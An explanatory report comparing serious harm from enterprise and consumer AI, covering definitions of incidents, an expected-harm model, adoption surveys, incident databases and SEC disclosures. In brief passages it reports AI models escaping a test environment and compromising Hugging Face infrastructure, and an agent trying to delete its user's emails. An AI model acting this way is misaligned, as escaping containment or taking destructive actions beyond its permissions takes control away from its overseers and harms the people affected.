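# Will serious AI harm come first from enterprise systems or from consumer products?

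## What counts as serious harm, and which AI is enterprise or consumer?

Artificial intelligence (AI) reaches people by two routes. They use a product themselves for their own purposes, such as a chatbot, a companion app or an image generator. Or an organisation builds AI into its work, which affects people when they apply for a loan, are treated in hospital or come to the attention of the police. Regulators and safety researchers have limited time and money, so it matters which route has done serious damage so far and which is likely to do more next. People disagree about this partly because "enterprise", "serious" and "first" can each mean more than one thing, and the answer depends on which meaning is used.

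### Who chooses, who operates, who gets hurt

Enterprise AI means AI that an organisation, public or private, builds into its own work, whether or not the people affected know of it. Consumer AI means products that individuals choose and use for their own purposes. The category depends on who chose the system, who operates it and who bears the harm when it fails. In the plainest consumer case, one person fills all three roles, such as someone who downloads a chatbot, uses it and is harmed by its bad advice. The roles are split in the plainest enterprise case, as when a bank chooses and runs a credit-scoring model and an applicant is refused a loan because the model wrongly marks them as unreliable.

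Whether a case counts as enterprise or consumer depends on who chose the AI system and who operates it. Who bears the harm is a separate question, which helps show whether the victim could have walked away. A chatbot user can close the app, at least in principle, while a loan applicant may never learn that a model had a part in the decision. Both kinds of system can also harm third parties, people who neither use nor operate the system, such as a pedestrian hit by a driverless car or a schoolgirl whose classmate uses an image generator to turn her photograph into a fake nude. The schoolgirl's case is misuse, the deliberate use of a working AI tool to harm someone else. It fits the consumer label poorly because the product did what its user wanted and the victim never chose it.

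European law makes a similar distinction. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use (European Commission, *Article 3*). The term covers a hospital using an AI system but not a patient asking a chatbot about a rash at home. *Recital 13* (2024), an explanatory note to the Act available from DATUREX, adds that a system may affect people other than its deployer.

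### Three cases near the border

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers read the airline's defence as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Rivers also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part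 of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. As Business Law Today points out, this is not a court decision, which limits its weight as a precedent.

Moffatt's case involved enterprise AI, even though a customer typed the question, because Air Canada installed the chatbot and was the only party able to correct it. Moffatt chose the airline, and the chatbot came with it. The case matters less than it may seem, because a few hundred dollars is far from serious harm and a simple script may have produced the wrong answer. The airline never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it ran, and the conversation took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

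An employee's use of a personal chatbot at work is harder to classify. Suppose a payroll clerk pastes a spreadsheet into a private chatbot account to work out redundancy payments, and the chatbot gets them wrong. The clerk chose the product and operates it, which points to consumer AI, but the purpose is the employer's, and the people who lose money are colleagues who never saw the chatbot. The EU Act's exemption does not cover the clerk, because the use is professional. Whether the clerk or the firm is the deployer depends on whose authority the clerk was acting under, and a firm that does not know about the practice has hardly authorised it. The fairest label is therefore mixed. The case becomes an enterprise one once managers learn of the practice and come to rely on it, because the firm has then in effect made the chatbot part of its work.

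A robotaxi is clearly enterprise AI. Passengers hail it with an app, but they are only buying a ride. A company chooses the driving software, runs the fleet and can quickly take every car off the road. A private car with automated driving features is consumer AI, because the owner chooses it, switches the features on and is supposed to watch the road. The two cars could run similar software and kill pedestrians in the same way, yet one death would count as enterprise harm and the other as consumer harm. Anyone comparing accidents involving automated cars therefore has to establish who was operating each car before counting the deaths.

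### Incidents, hazards and serious harm

The most widely shared vocabulary for AI harm comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) distinguishes AI incidents, in which harm happens, from AI hazards, in which it plausibly could happen. Near misses count as hazards. The paper defines serious incidents as a subset of incidents, in wording close to that of the EU AI Act.

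| Harm to | OECD: incident | OECD: serious incident | EU AI Act: serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Any injury or harm to health, including mental health | Death or serious harm to health | Death or serious harm to health |
| Critical infrastructure | Any disruption of its running | Disruption both serious and irreversible | Disruption both serious and irreversible |
| Rights | Violation of human rights, or breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | The same, if serious | Breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights |
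| Property and surroundings | Harm to property, communities or the environment | The same, if serious | Serious harm to property or the environment |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change the Act's definition of a serious incident.

The two right-hand columns are worded almost identically but differ in application, mainly in how they treat misuse. Perset and Aranda count harm from intentional misuse and from uses outside a system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which explains when a company must report a serious incident, would limit the term to intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and would exclude harm that results from users' unexpected errors. Under the draft, the rights clause covers only large-scale interference with fundamental rights.

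Under the draft guidance, an AI fault counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, even when a human made the last decision. If software misreads a scan and a doctor gives the wrong treatment because of it, the software has indirectly caused the injury. The European Commission's other examples of indirect harm also involve enterprise systems: a credit score, a tool that wrongly rates a patient as low-risk and a filter for job applications. The guidance covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so official reports under it will probably lean towards enterprise systems regardless of where harm occurs. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty, but it may not cover every serious incident. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts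 AI models. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) treat that event as reportable but warn that future ones may not be.

Some other sources define "incident" more broadly than the OECD. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes events that could have caused harm, such as near misses, which the OECD would call hazards. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, is also deliberately broad. Its *About* page gives three examples: an autonomous car that kills a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that causes a "flash crash", and a face-recognition system that gets an innocent person arrested. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology provides a stricter test, described in the database's *CSETv1 Charts*, which requires an identifiable victim, a harm,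 an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. Requiring a direct link makes this test narrower than the OECD's definition, which covers harm caused "directly or indirectly", and many events in the database fail it. Incident counts from different sources therefore measure different things.

A shorter list of harms works better for comparing enterprise and consumer AI. Serious harm here means death, grave injury or illness, loss of liberty or livelihood, very large financial loss, or disruption of an essential service. This is narrower than the official definitions in one respect, since a breach of rights counts only when it leads to a harm on the list, such as losing a job or being jailed. It is wider in another, because a disruption need not be irreversible. The European Commission's examples of irreversible disruption include infrastructure that needs physical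 rebuilding and records that cannot be restored. On that reading, a nationwide payment outage that ended the next morning would not meet the infrastructure clause, but it counts here because it could stop people from buying medicine that day.

### Three meanings of "first"

Someone who asks which side will cause serious harm first may mean which will cause the first death or grave injury, which will cause the first single event that harms very many people, or which will be first to build up the larger total harm. A person could consistently answer "consumer" to one of these questions and "enterprise" to another.

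If a single death counts as serious harm, the date of the first one depends mostly on how early a technology came into use and how often people use it in dangerous settings. A product with hundreds of millions of users can quickly cause a death even if it is very safe per conversation. But enterprise systems came into use decades earlier, so much depends on how simple a machine can be and still count as AI.

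A mass event needs something that connects many people, such as a shared power line, a common payment network or a single rule that an agency applies to every claimant. Enterprise AI has more of these connections. The most severe mass events are what Perset and Aranda call AI disasters, serious incidents that disrupt a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. It is not always obvious whether many harms count as one event, as when a benefits agency's software wrongly cuts off ten thousand families over two years. A workable rule is to count them as one event if fixing a single fault would have prevented them all. Under this rule, a chatbot update that worsens the advice given to every user overnight is also one event. Consumer AI can therefore produce mass events too, though the victims would be scattered and might take months to find each other.

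The third sense of "first" compares running totals of harm. Small harms add to the total even if none of them makes the news. The OECD definition includes the phrase "series of events" so that smaller incidents can together amount to a serious one. The lead in a running total can also change in a day, while the other two "firsts" can't change once they have happened.

### Expected harm

Both the European Commission's text of the Act and the OECD paper treat risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. For comparing two kinds of AI it helps to split the likelihood into parts:

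expected harm = number of uses × chance of failure per use × chance that nobody catches the failure × severity

The third factor is whether anyone catches an error before it does damage. In the Air Canada case, nobody at the airline caught a wrong answer before a customer acted on it, and the tribunal declined to hold the customer responsible for catching it. A hospital can tolerate a mediocre first reader of scans if a second reader checks every one, but a person using a chatbot alone has nobody else to check its answers.

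This example uses invented numbers to compare a chatbot that gives health advice with a system that helps control a power grid, where an uncaught failure blacks out a region in midwinter. Severity is the number of people who die or are gravely injured per uncaught failure.

| | Health chatbot | Grid control |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per year | 1,000,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Chance of failure per use | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
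| Chance that nobody catches it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Uncaught failures per year | 100 | 0.01 |
| Victims per uncaught failure | 1 | 10,000 |
| Expected victims per year | 100 | 100 |

The two systems have the same expected number of victims, about 100 a year, but the chatbot harms someone every three or four days, while the grid system fails badly once a century on average. If grid failures strike independently and at a steady rate, there is about a 90% chance that ten years pass without one. The chatbot would then have roughly 1,000 victims and the grid system none. In the remaining 10% or so of cases, the grid system would have at least 10,000. Which system had the larger total would therefore depend on when the count stopped, but the first death would almost certainly come from the chatbot and the first mass event from the grid system.

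The formula requires a common unit of severity, but there is no obvious way to weigh a death against a year of wrongful imprisonment. Its factors also affect one another. People check a machine less carefully when it is usually right, so a lower failure rate can make the remaining failures more likely to go unnoticed.

The more difficult problem is estimating the rates of harm. A few months of good reporting would establish the chatbot's rate fairly well, but ten years without a disaster would be weak evidence about the grid system's. If the true rate were 0.3 disasters a year, thirty times the figure in the table, a decade without one would still occur about one time in twenty, which is only just rare enough to reject that rate by the usual statistical standard. At that rate, the grid system's expected toll would be 3,000 victims a year instead of 100.

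## How many people and firms rely on AI, and what may it do for them?

The expected-harm formula starts with the number of uses, but public statistics are mostly counts of users for consumer AI and of firms for enterprise AI. These counts are hard to compare because one chatbot user is one exposed person, while one bank may run a model that judges millions of applicants.

### Chatbot users

OpenAI's ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in late February 2026. On 31 July, OpenAI announced that its models had passed one billion active users and two million businesses, CTV News reported. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Adam Fry as saying that the count then rose to 1.2 billion in about two months. OpenAI's weekly figure was still about 1.2 billion in early December, a third more than in February. Other chatbots, such as Gemini, Meta AI, Grok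 and Claude, add to the number of people exposed, but their totals can't be added together because many people use more than one.

OpenAI's figures also mix consumer and enterprise use. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, but that total includes an undisclosed number of business subscriptions (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). The Real-Time Population Survey separates the two better. Its researchers ask individual Americans every quarter about generative AI, which produces text or images. In November 2025, about 50% of the population used it outside work and 41% of the workforce used it at work, according to the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Only 12% had used it at work daily in the previous week.

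Much of this use is looking things up. Fry put ChatGPT's "search-like" queries at roughly a fifth of Google's query volume, though that depends on what OpenAI counts as search-like. Young people also often ask AI for advice. In a study published in November 2026, Gallup and the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 online in 16 countries. They found that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, found a similar result in its survey of young people in 11 countries. More than a third had an AI companion, and most of those found it easier to confide in than some friends or relatives (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*,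 2026).

Heavy use is less common among the young than these figures may suggest. In the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, only 20% of Gallup's respondents used AI at least once a day, compared with about 35% in Japan and Italy and almost 40% in Brazil. Nearly half of the respondents in the three English-speaking countries had used it at most a few times in the past month. The 68% who had asked for advice could have wanted anything from a recipe to a safe dose of a painkiller, and the kind of advice matters more for estimating risk than the share who asked for it.

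### One firm in five, or four in five?

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the main regular survey of AI use by American firms. Every two weeks it goes to about 200,000 businesses out of a sample of 1.2 million, and in late 2025 about 20,000 replied each time. In the round covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6% said they had used AI in the last two weeks, up from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

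*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes two changes to the bureau's question about AI use. Until November 2025 the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services". The bureau then widened it to any business function, and the share of manufacturers reporting AI use rose by 7.5 percentage points, more than doubling. In October 2026 an executive order led the bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI". The next two rounds gave 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

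Other methods give much higher figures. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveys business executives, and its November 2025 results imply that 78% of the US labour force works at firms that have adopted AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively use AI. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, measures adoption by spending. In *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, it put the share of businesses using AI at 46.6% in January 2026 and called the official figures implausibly low. By September 2026 more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which apparently draws on Ramp's data.

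Adoption estimates differ partly because some researchers count firms and others count employees. According to Allen, businesses with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56.2% of workers. If all of those businesses used AI and no others did, adoption would be 0.9% counted by firms and 56.2% counted by employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) calculates adoption both ways, using Census data from November 2025 to January 2026.

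| Source | What the figure counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonney and colleagues | US firms using AI in a business function | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 18% |
| Bonney and colleagues | The same, weighted by employees | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 32% |
| Kent Applied | US firms that used AI in the last two weeks | To 4 Oct 2026 | 24.6% |
| Allen | US workers who use generative AI at work | Nov 2025 | 41% |
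| FRED Blog | Businesses that pay for an AI product or service | Sept 2026 | Over 50% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms using AI, by executives' account, in four countries | Published Feb 2026 | 69% |
| Allen | US labour force at firms that have adopted AI, by executives' account | Nov 2025 | 78% |

Allen thinks the gap is probably due mainly to differences in samples and in the unit counted. Weighting alone seems to explain much less. It raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%, which accounts for only 14 of the 60 points between the Census result and the executives' 78%. Even among firms with at least 250 employees, only 40.7% reported using AI in the Census rounds up to early October 2026.

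The rest of the gap probably has several causes. About one in ten Census respondents said they did not know whether their firm used AI, whereas senior executives should be more likely to know. Executives may also feel pressure to present their firms as users of AI, as Allen notes. And respondents may differ on what counts as using AI, since some might include drafting a few emails while others might include only tools the business depends on.

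The high figures are therefore a better measure of how widely firms have tried AI than of how much they rely on it. In the four-country survey, more than two-thirds of executives used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Among US firms that use AI, 57% use it in only one to three business functions, according to TechInformed's report on the Census researchers' paper.

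Workers also sometimes use AI when their firm has not adopted it, and the reverse happens too. Bonney and colleagues found employees using AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function. A question about the firm's own systems can easily miss workers such as a payroll clerk with a private chatbot account.

### What the AI may do

Adoption is a poor measure of danger because it leaves out authority, meaning what a system may do without a person's agreement. Suppose one hospital uses AI in ten departments to draft letters, which staff read before sending, and another uses it only to change the drug dose on its infusion pumps, without asking a nurse. Counting departments makes the first hospital look ten times as exposed, even though its staff can catch a bad letter before it hurts anyone and nobody at the second hospital checks a dose before it reaches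 the patient. In the expected-harm formula, more adoption usually means more uses, while more authority raises the chance that nobody catches a failure and can also raise the severity.

A ladder with four rungs makes the differences easier to see:

1. **The AI informs.** It summarises a file or answers a question, and a person works out what to do.
2. **The AI recommends.** It proposes a particular decision, which a person can accept or reject.
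3. **The AI acts with approval.** It prepares an action and carries it out once a person agrees.
4. **The AI acts alone.** It carries out the action without asking, though people may set limits beforehand or be able to stop it.

The examples below show where some typical uses would sit. They are illustrations and carry no information about how common each use is.

| | Informs | Recommends | Acts with approval | Acts alone |
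|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Summarises a loan file | Suggests refusing a loan | Freezes an account after an analyst agrees | Blocks a suspicious card payment |
| Hospitals | Writes up a consultation | Suggests a diagnosis from a scan | Sends a test order after a doctor signs it | Moves an urgent scan up the reading queue |
| Software operations | Explains an error log | Suggests a repair | Runs a command after an engineer agrees | Changes a live system |
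| Industrial control | Forecasts a pump's wear | Suggests a new temperature | Changes the temperature after an operator agrees | Adjusts equipment within set limits |

How much an AI system may do without human approval is a poor guide to the harm it could cause unless we also know how many people it affects. A card-fraud filter has to act alone because the customer is waiting at the till, but a wrong block affects one payment and a phone call can usually put it right. A credit model that only makes recommendations can do more damage if staff always follow them, because one fault then affects every applicant. Requiring human approval can also be a weaker safeguard than it looks. An analyst who has to clear 400 alerts in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, even without breaks.

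In the available data, most business use is near the bottom of the ladder. Bonney and colleagues found that employees use AI mainly for writing, analysing documents and searching for information, and that 66% of firms use it to help with tasks people already do. Only 2% reported cutting jobs because of it. AI-using firms most often use it in sales and marketing (52%), where a mistake such as a bad advertising slogan rarely injures anyone.

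For the four fields in the table, the figures measure how many firms use AI but give little information about what the AI is allowed to do. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 33.9% of finance and insurance firms used AI in the survey round ending 3 May 2026. That is well above the national rate, but a firm counted as using AI could have a chatbot that drafts emails or a model that can refuse loans.

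The share in health care and social assistance reached 27.6% in the round ending 4 October. That sector includes child care, so the figure is weak evidence of AI use in hospitals. Nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care.

Software operations are even harder to pick out. Of the US firms that use AI in a business function, 41% use it in information technology, or about 7% of all firms. But "information technology" covers everything from answering help-desk questions to running servers. AI can also gain authority without any change in adoption. When an engineer stops requiring an AI agent (a system that takes actions, such as running commands) to ask before each command, the agent gains authority, but the firm's answer to the Census Bureau about whether it uses AI stays the same.

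Industrial control looks less exposed if judged only by adoption rates. Roughly 12% of manufacturing businesses and under 10% of transportation businesses reported using AI in an April supplement to the Census survey, according to the Minneapolis Fed. These low rates are only mildly reassuring, because a few plants or network operators could account for most of the possible damage.

The surveys probably also undercount AI that acts without human approval more than they undercount chatbots. EIG (2026), a US think tank's report on measuring AI's economic effects, warns that people may not know they are using AI when it is part of specialised software. An employee who opens a chatbot knows that it is AI, but a fraud filter or an equipment controller inside a purchased system can run for years without anybody thinking of it as AI. These are also the kinds of software most likely to act without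 approval.

Consumer AI mostly informs and recommends, leaving users to act, but some products are starting to act for them. In December 2026 OpenAI began rolling out Dots, an always-on AI agent, to paying ChatGPT users worldwide. Its spread could change what consumer AI can do to people's money and accounts, even if ChatGPT gains no new users.

### The missing numbers

The most important missing number is how many firms let AI act alone on critical systems, such as payment networks, hospital equipment or power grids. None of the adoption figures above measures this, including the finding that 66% of firms use AI to assist with existing tasks. A firm counted in that 66% can have hundreds of employees drafting text with AI and also one agent with permission to change its main database.

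Two further gaps make the comparison with consumer AI difficult. Counts of firms do not show how many people a system affects. And if a survey asked firms whether a person must approve each action, the answers would not show how often approvers refuse. An approver may never refuse because the system is excellent or because they have stopped checking.

The Census Bureau could narrow the largest gap by adding one question to a survey it already sends out every two weeks. It could ask whether, in the last two weeks, any AI system moved money, changed a live computer system, controlled equipment or altered a patient's treatment without a person's approval. Respondents who don't know what their software does would still answer incorrectly. But even rough answers, split by industry and firm size, would be more useful for judging the danger than another estimate of the adoption rate.

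## What do incident databases show, and what do they miss?

Adoption surveys count users and firms but don't record failures. The main public evidence of failures is a handful of databases that collect reports of AI harm, mostly from the news. These databases show what kinds of harm occur but are a poor guide to how often. They probably miss different shares of the harm from enterprise and consumer AI.

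### How an event becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* points out that US law requires the aviation industry to report its incidents. The database had no mandatory reports to draw on, and its first entries came from Google searches. Today anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires each entry to have a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. To judge causation, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

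Editors normally leave out routine outages with no documented harm and errors confined to testing or private drafts. A machine that detects its own fault and shuts down safely doesn't usually count as a near miss either. These rules are sensible for a record of harm, but they leave the database with little information about how often a company's safeguards only just prevent harm.

People also choose and describe the events in the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) say it contains over 2,000 incidents and value it for covering people who never used the system that harmed them. The repository's entries give the operator, sector, country and year, according to a comparison of database fields in *Why We Need to Know More*.

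The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* described in September 2025 how the monitor uses software to find and classify events in the news. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes in the roughly 1,000 daily events that involve AI. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event gets the most common label. Articles published more than four days after an event are likely to be recorded as a separate event, so one incident that leads to a long court case could produce several entries. The OECD does not verify the news reports. Its page puts the number of incidents and hazards at around 10 a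 day in one place and 30 in another.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, labeling each incident by intent, type of risk, severity and other features. Because the tracker collects no incidents of its own, a pattern that appears in both sources counts as one piece of evidence.

### The 148 entries from May to July 2026

Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) covers the 148 entries added to the database from May to July 2026 and groups them into ten themes. The table below sorts those themes by who or what caused the harm.

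| Kind of event | Groups in the roundup | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Scams and impersonation (27), influence operations (25), synthetic sexual imagery (12) | 64 |
| Institutional or enterprise failure | Errors in legal and other formal records (19), public-sector power and automated decisions (8), jobs, pricing and profiling (5) | 32 |
| Physical systems | Robotaxis, robots, medical navigation and similar (18) | 18 |
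| Harm to a product's own user | Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice (11) | 11 |
| Unclear | Privacy, identity and reputation (12), AI agents and cybersecurity (11) | 23 |

Misuse is the largest category even without the privacy group, which contains many more cases of it, such as a four-year catfishing campaign. The group on agents and cybersecurity covers varied incidents, including ransomware driven by a language model, a Meta support bot that let attackers take over Instagram accounts, and an agent that tried to delete its user's emails.

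Judging by their titles, at least six of the 11 chatbot entries concern violence or threats against other people, so at most five have the user as the victim. The titles also indicate that an organisation was running the machine in at least 13 of the 18 physical cases, and nine of those 13 involve robotaxis. Adding the 13 to the 32 institutional failures gives about 45 enterprise entries. That total is approximate, partly because some of the lawyers who filed invented citations may have used a chatbot that their firm never chose.

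Most of the 45 enterprise entries are minor by this report's standard of serious harm, such as a delivery robot crashing into a bus shelter or software skipping names at a graduation ceremony. The more serious entries include two wrongful arrests after facial-recognition matches, a patient's stroke during sinus surgery, and a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school that reportedly involved an AI targeting system. The chatbot group includes a suicide and a suicide attempt. In nearly all these cases, the AI's role is only alleged.

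Atherton warns that the groups are editorial and do not measure how often each harm occurred, so none of these numbers should be read as rates. They also depend partly on where Atherton searched. After reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases, and 14 of the 25 entries in the influence operations group come from Kosovo, as does one of the scams. Without those 15 entries, the three misuse groups would fall from 43% of the batch to 37%.

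The batch also mixes old and new events. One of the wrongful arrests took place in Maryland in June 2021 and was added to the database almost five years later. An entry can cover any number of victims. A voice-cloning scam that cost a man in Indore about $2,000 is one entry, and so is a moderation system at Discord that reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake.

### Malice, malfunction or bad deployment?

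Across the whole AI Incident Database, MIT's classifier labels about half of the incidents as intentional. Malicious actors are the largest of its seven risk domains, and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up the vast majority of that domain. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reports 1,498 incidents in an export of 10 June 2026, of which 567 (38%) fall under malicious actors, 314 (21%) under system failures and limitations, and 243 (16%) under discrimination and toxicity. Only 42 fall under human-computer interaction, the domain that covers over-reliance on AI.

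A machine classifier assigns these labels. MIT reports that it agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, so individual labels can still be wrong, and advises treating the patterns as indicative. The larger problem is that even a better classifier could label only the incidents somebody has submitted.

The label "intentional" also hides a question about whose intention it was. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes six ways in which AI leads to harm. Three are intentional:

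- **Harm by design:** the developer builds the system for a harmful purpose, as with an app that undresses people in photographs.
- **Misuse:** a user turns a system to harm against its developer's wishes.
- **Attacks:** someone manipulates or breaks into the AI system itself.

The other three are unintentional:

- **AI failure:** the system makes errors, malfunctions or gives biased results.
- **Failure of human oversight:** the person in charge doesn't notice or overrule a bad output.
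- **Integration harm:** the system works as intended but does damage in the setting where an organisation has put it.

Hoffmann then classified a random sample of 200 incidents from the database, allowing more than one mechanism per incident. AI failure was by far the most common mechanism, with 89 incidents. In 48 others, there was too little information to tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built a harmful one. Hoffmann concludes that most incidents arise unintentionally, while MIT's figure is "about half". The difference may be small in practice, since the two projects used different categories and the database has grown by several hundred entries since Hoffmann's report.

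*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving minors and assigns each a single main cause. It attributes 779 (59%) to how people and organisations deployed and governed the AI, 297 (22%) to misuse, 196 (15%) to the model's own behaviour and 59 (4%) to privacy and data handling. The most common specific cause, with 398 incidents, was using AI in a way that broke the norms of its setting. For example, Snap's chatbot discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

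The 59% includes failures in consumer products, such as Snap's release of its chatbot, so it is not the share of harm that comes from enterprise AI. The percentages are also uncertain. Two coders agreed only moderately on the causes (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 0.80 is the usual threshold for firm conclusions), and Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional. Because 1,143 of the incidents came from the OECD's monitor, the results mostly describe the incidents its news feed picks up.

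The share of harm due to misuse therefore ranges from about a fifth to about a half, depending on the sample and on what the researchers counted as a cause. None of these classifications separates enterprise from consumer AI. The AI Incident Database has a field for the deployer, but its editors apply the term to anyone who chose, operated or intentionally used the system, including employers, private users and attackers. Its October 2026 guide lists a tag for "enterprise AI systems", which should help with future counts, but editors don't have to add such tags to old entries, so searches for it will probably miss many earlier cases.

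### What companies tell their investors

Companies are often the first to know that their AI has failed. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of this they make public, using filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. Companies registered with the SEC must disclose any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be held liable for misleading statements.

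The researchers merged the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor and removed duplicates and hazards, which left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. They gathered 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI in at least one incident. Language models sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types, and their labels closely matched those of a human coder. For each incident, the researchers checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next filing. They could do this for only 1,901 incidents, because the rest had no SEC-registered provider or deployer, or the company had no filing before the incident or none after it.

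Half of the 1,901 incidents involved a type of risk that the company disclosed neither before nor after the incident. The type of risk was disclosed for 67% of system failures, such as false outputs and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of "social system harms", such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%).

The 67% figure overstates how much investors were told about the failures, because a general warning that AI may make mistakes is enough to cover thousands of different errors. The 1.7% figure may be too low, since it counts only securities filings and would miss a failure that a company admitted in a blog post. A single accident can also be too small to matter to investors in a company the size of Alphabet. Disclosure has improved too, with the share of incidents of an undisclosed type falling from 68% in 2022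 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

The most useful result for comparing enterprise and consumer AI is that companies had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they supplied the AI, but in 24% where they only deployed someone else's. Many organisations that use enterprise AI, such as banks that buy credit models, are in the second group. The evidence on them is thin, though, because Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the matched incidents. The sample also excludes public agencies and private companies, including OpenAI, which has more recorded incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

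The study also shows how much a filter can change the apparent pattern of harm. Malicious use makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 matched incidents, largely because reports of it often don't name the company behind the AI. Misuse would therefore look like a minor problem to someone who saw only the matched incidents. The share of system safety failures rises from 13% of all incidents to 30% of the matched ones.

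### Why enterprise failures are harder to see

An incident usually reaches a database only after somebody outside the organisation has noticed the harm, suspected AI was involved and persuaded a journalist, court or regulator to take an interest. Enterprise AI makes each step harder. A person whose insurance claim is wrongly refused may think the refusal was correct. If they suspect a mistake, they may blame a clerk, because the letter may not mention AI.

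Organisations that know about a failure have reasons to keep quiet, including lawsuits and damage to their reputation. Popchanovska and colleagues argue that corporate denial protects a company's image but also delays the feedback that regulators, courts and the public need to correct the problem. Even an organisation willing to report a failure may lack a suitable way to record it. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) found no standard approach to documenting AI incidents in that field.

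Some harm is invisible even to the organisation causing it. Chicago's police began using ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, in 2016. An evaluation eight years later, which Hoffmann cites as a case of integration harm, found that the system had led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers therefore took longer to reach people who had called the emergency number. No single late arrival would have looked like an AI incident, and the harm emerged only when researchers compared response times. Hoffmann expects the database to under-represent this kind of harm because journalists favour attention-grabbing events. Atherton and McGregor also warn that harm inside private organisations, or harm that looks like ordinary administration, may be missing.

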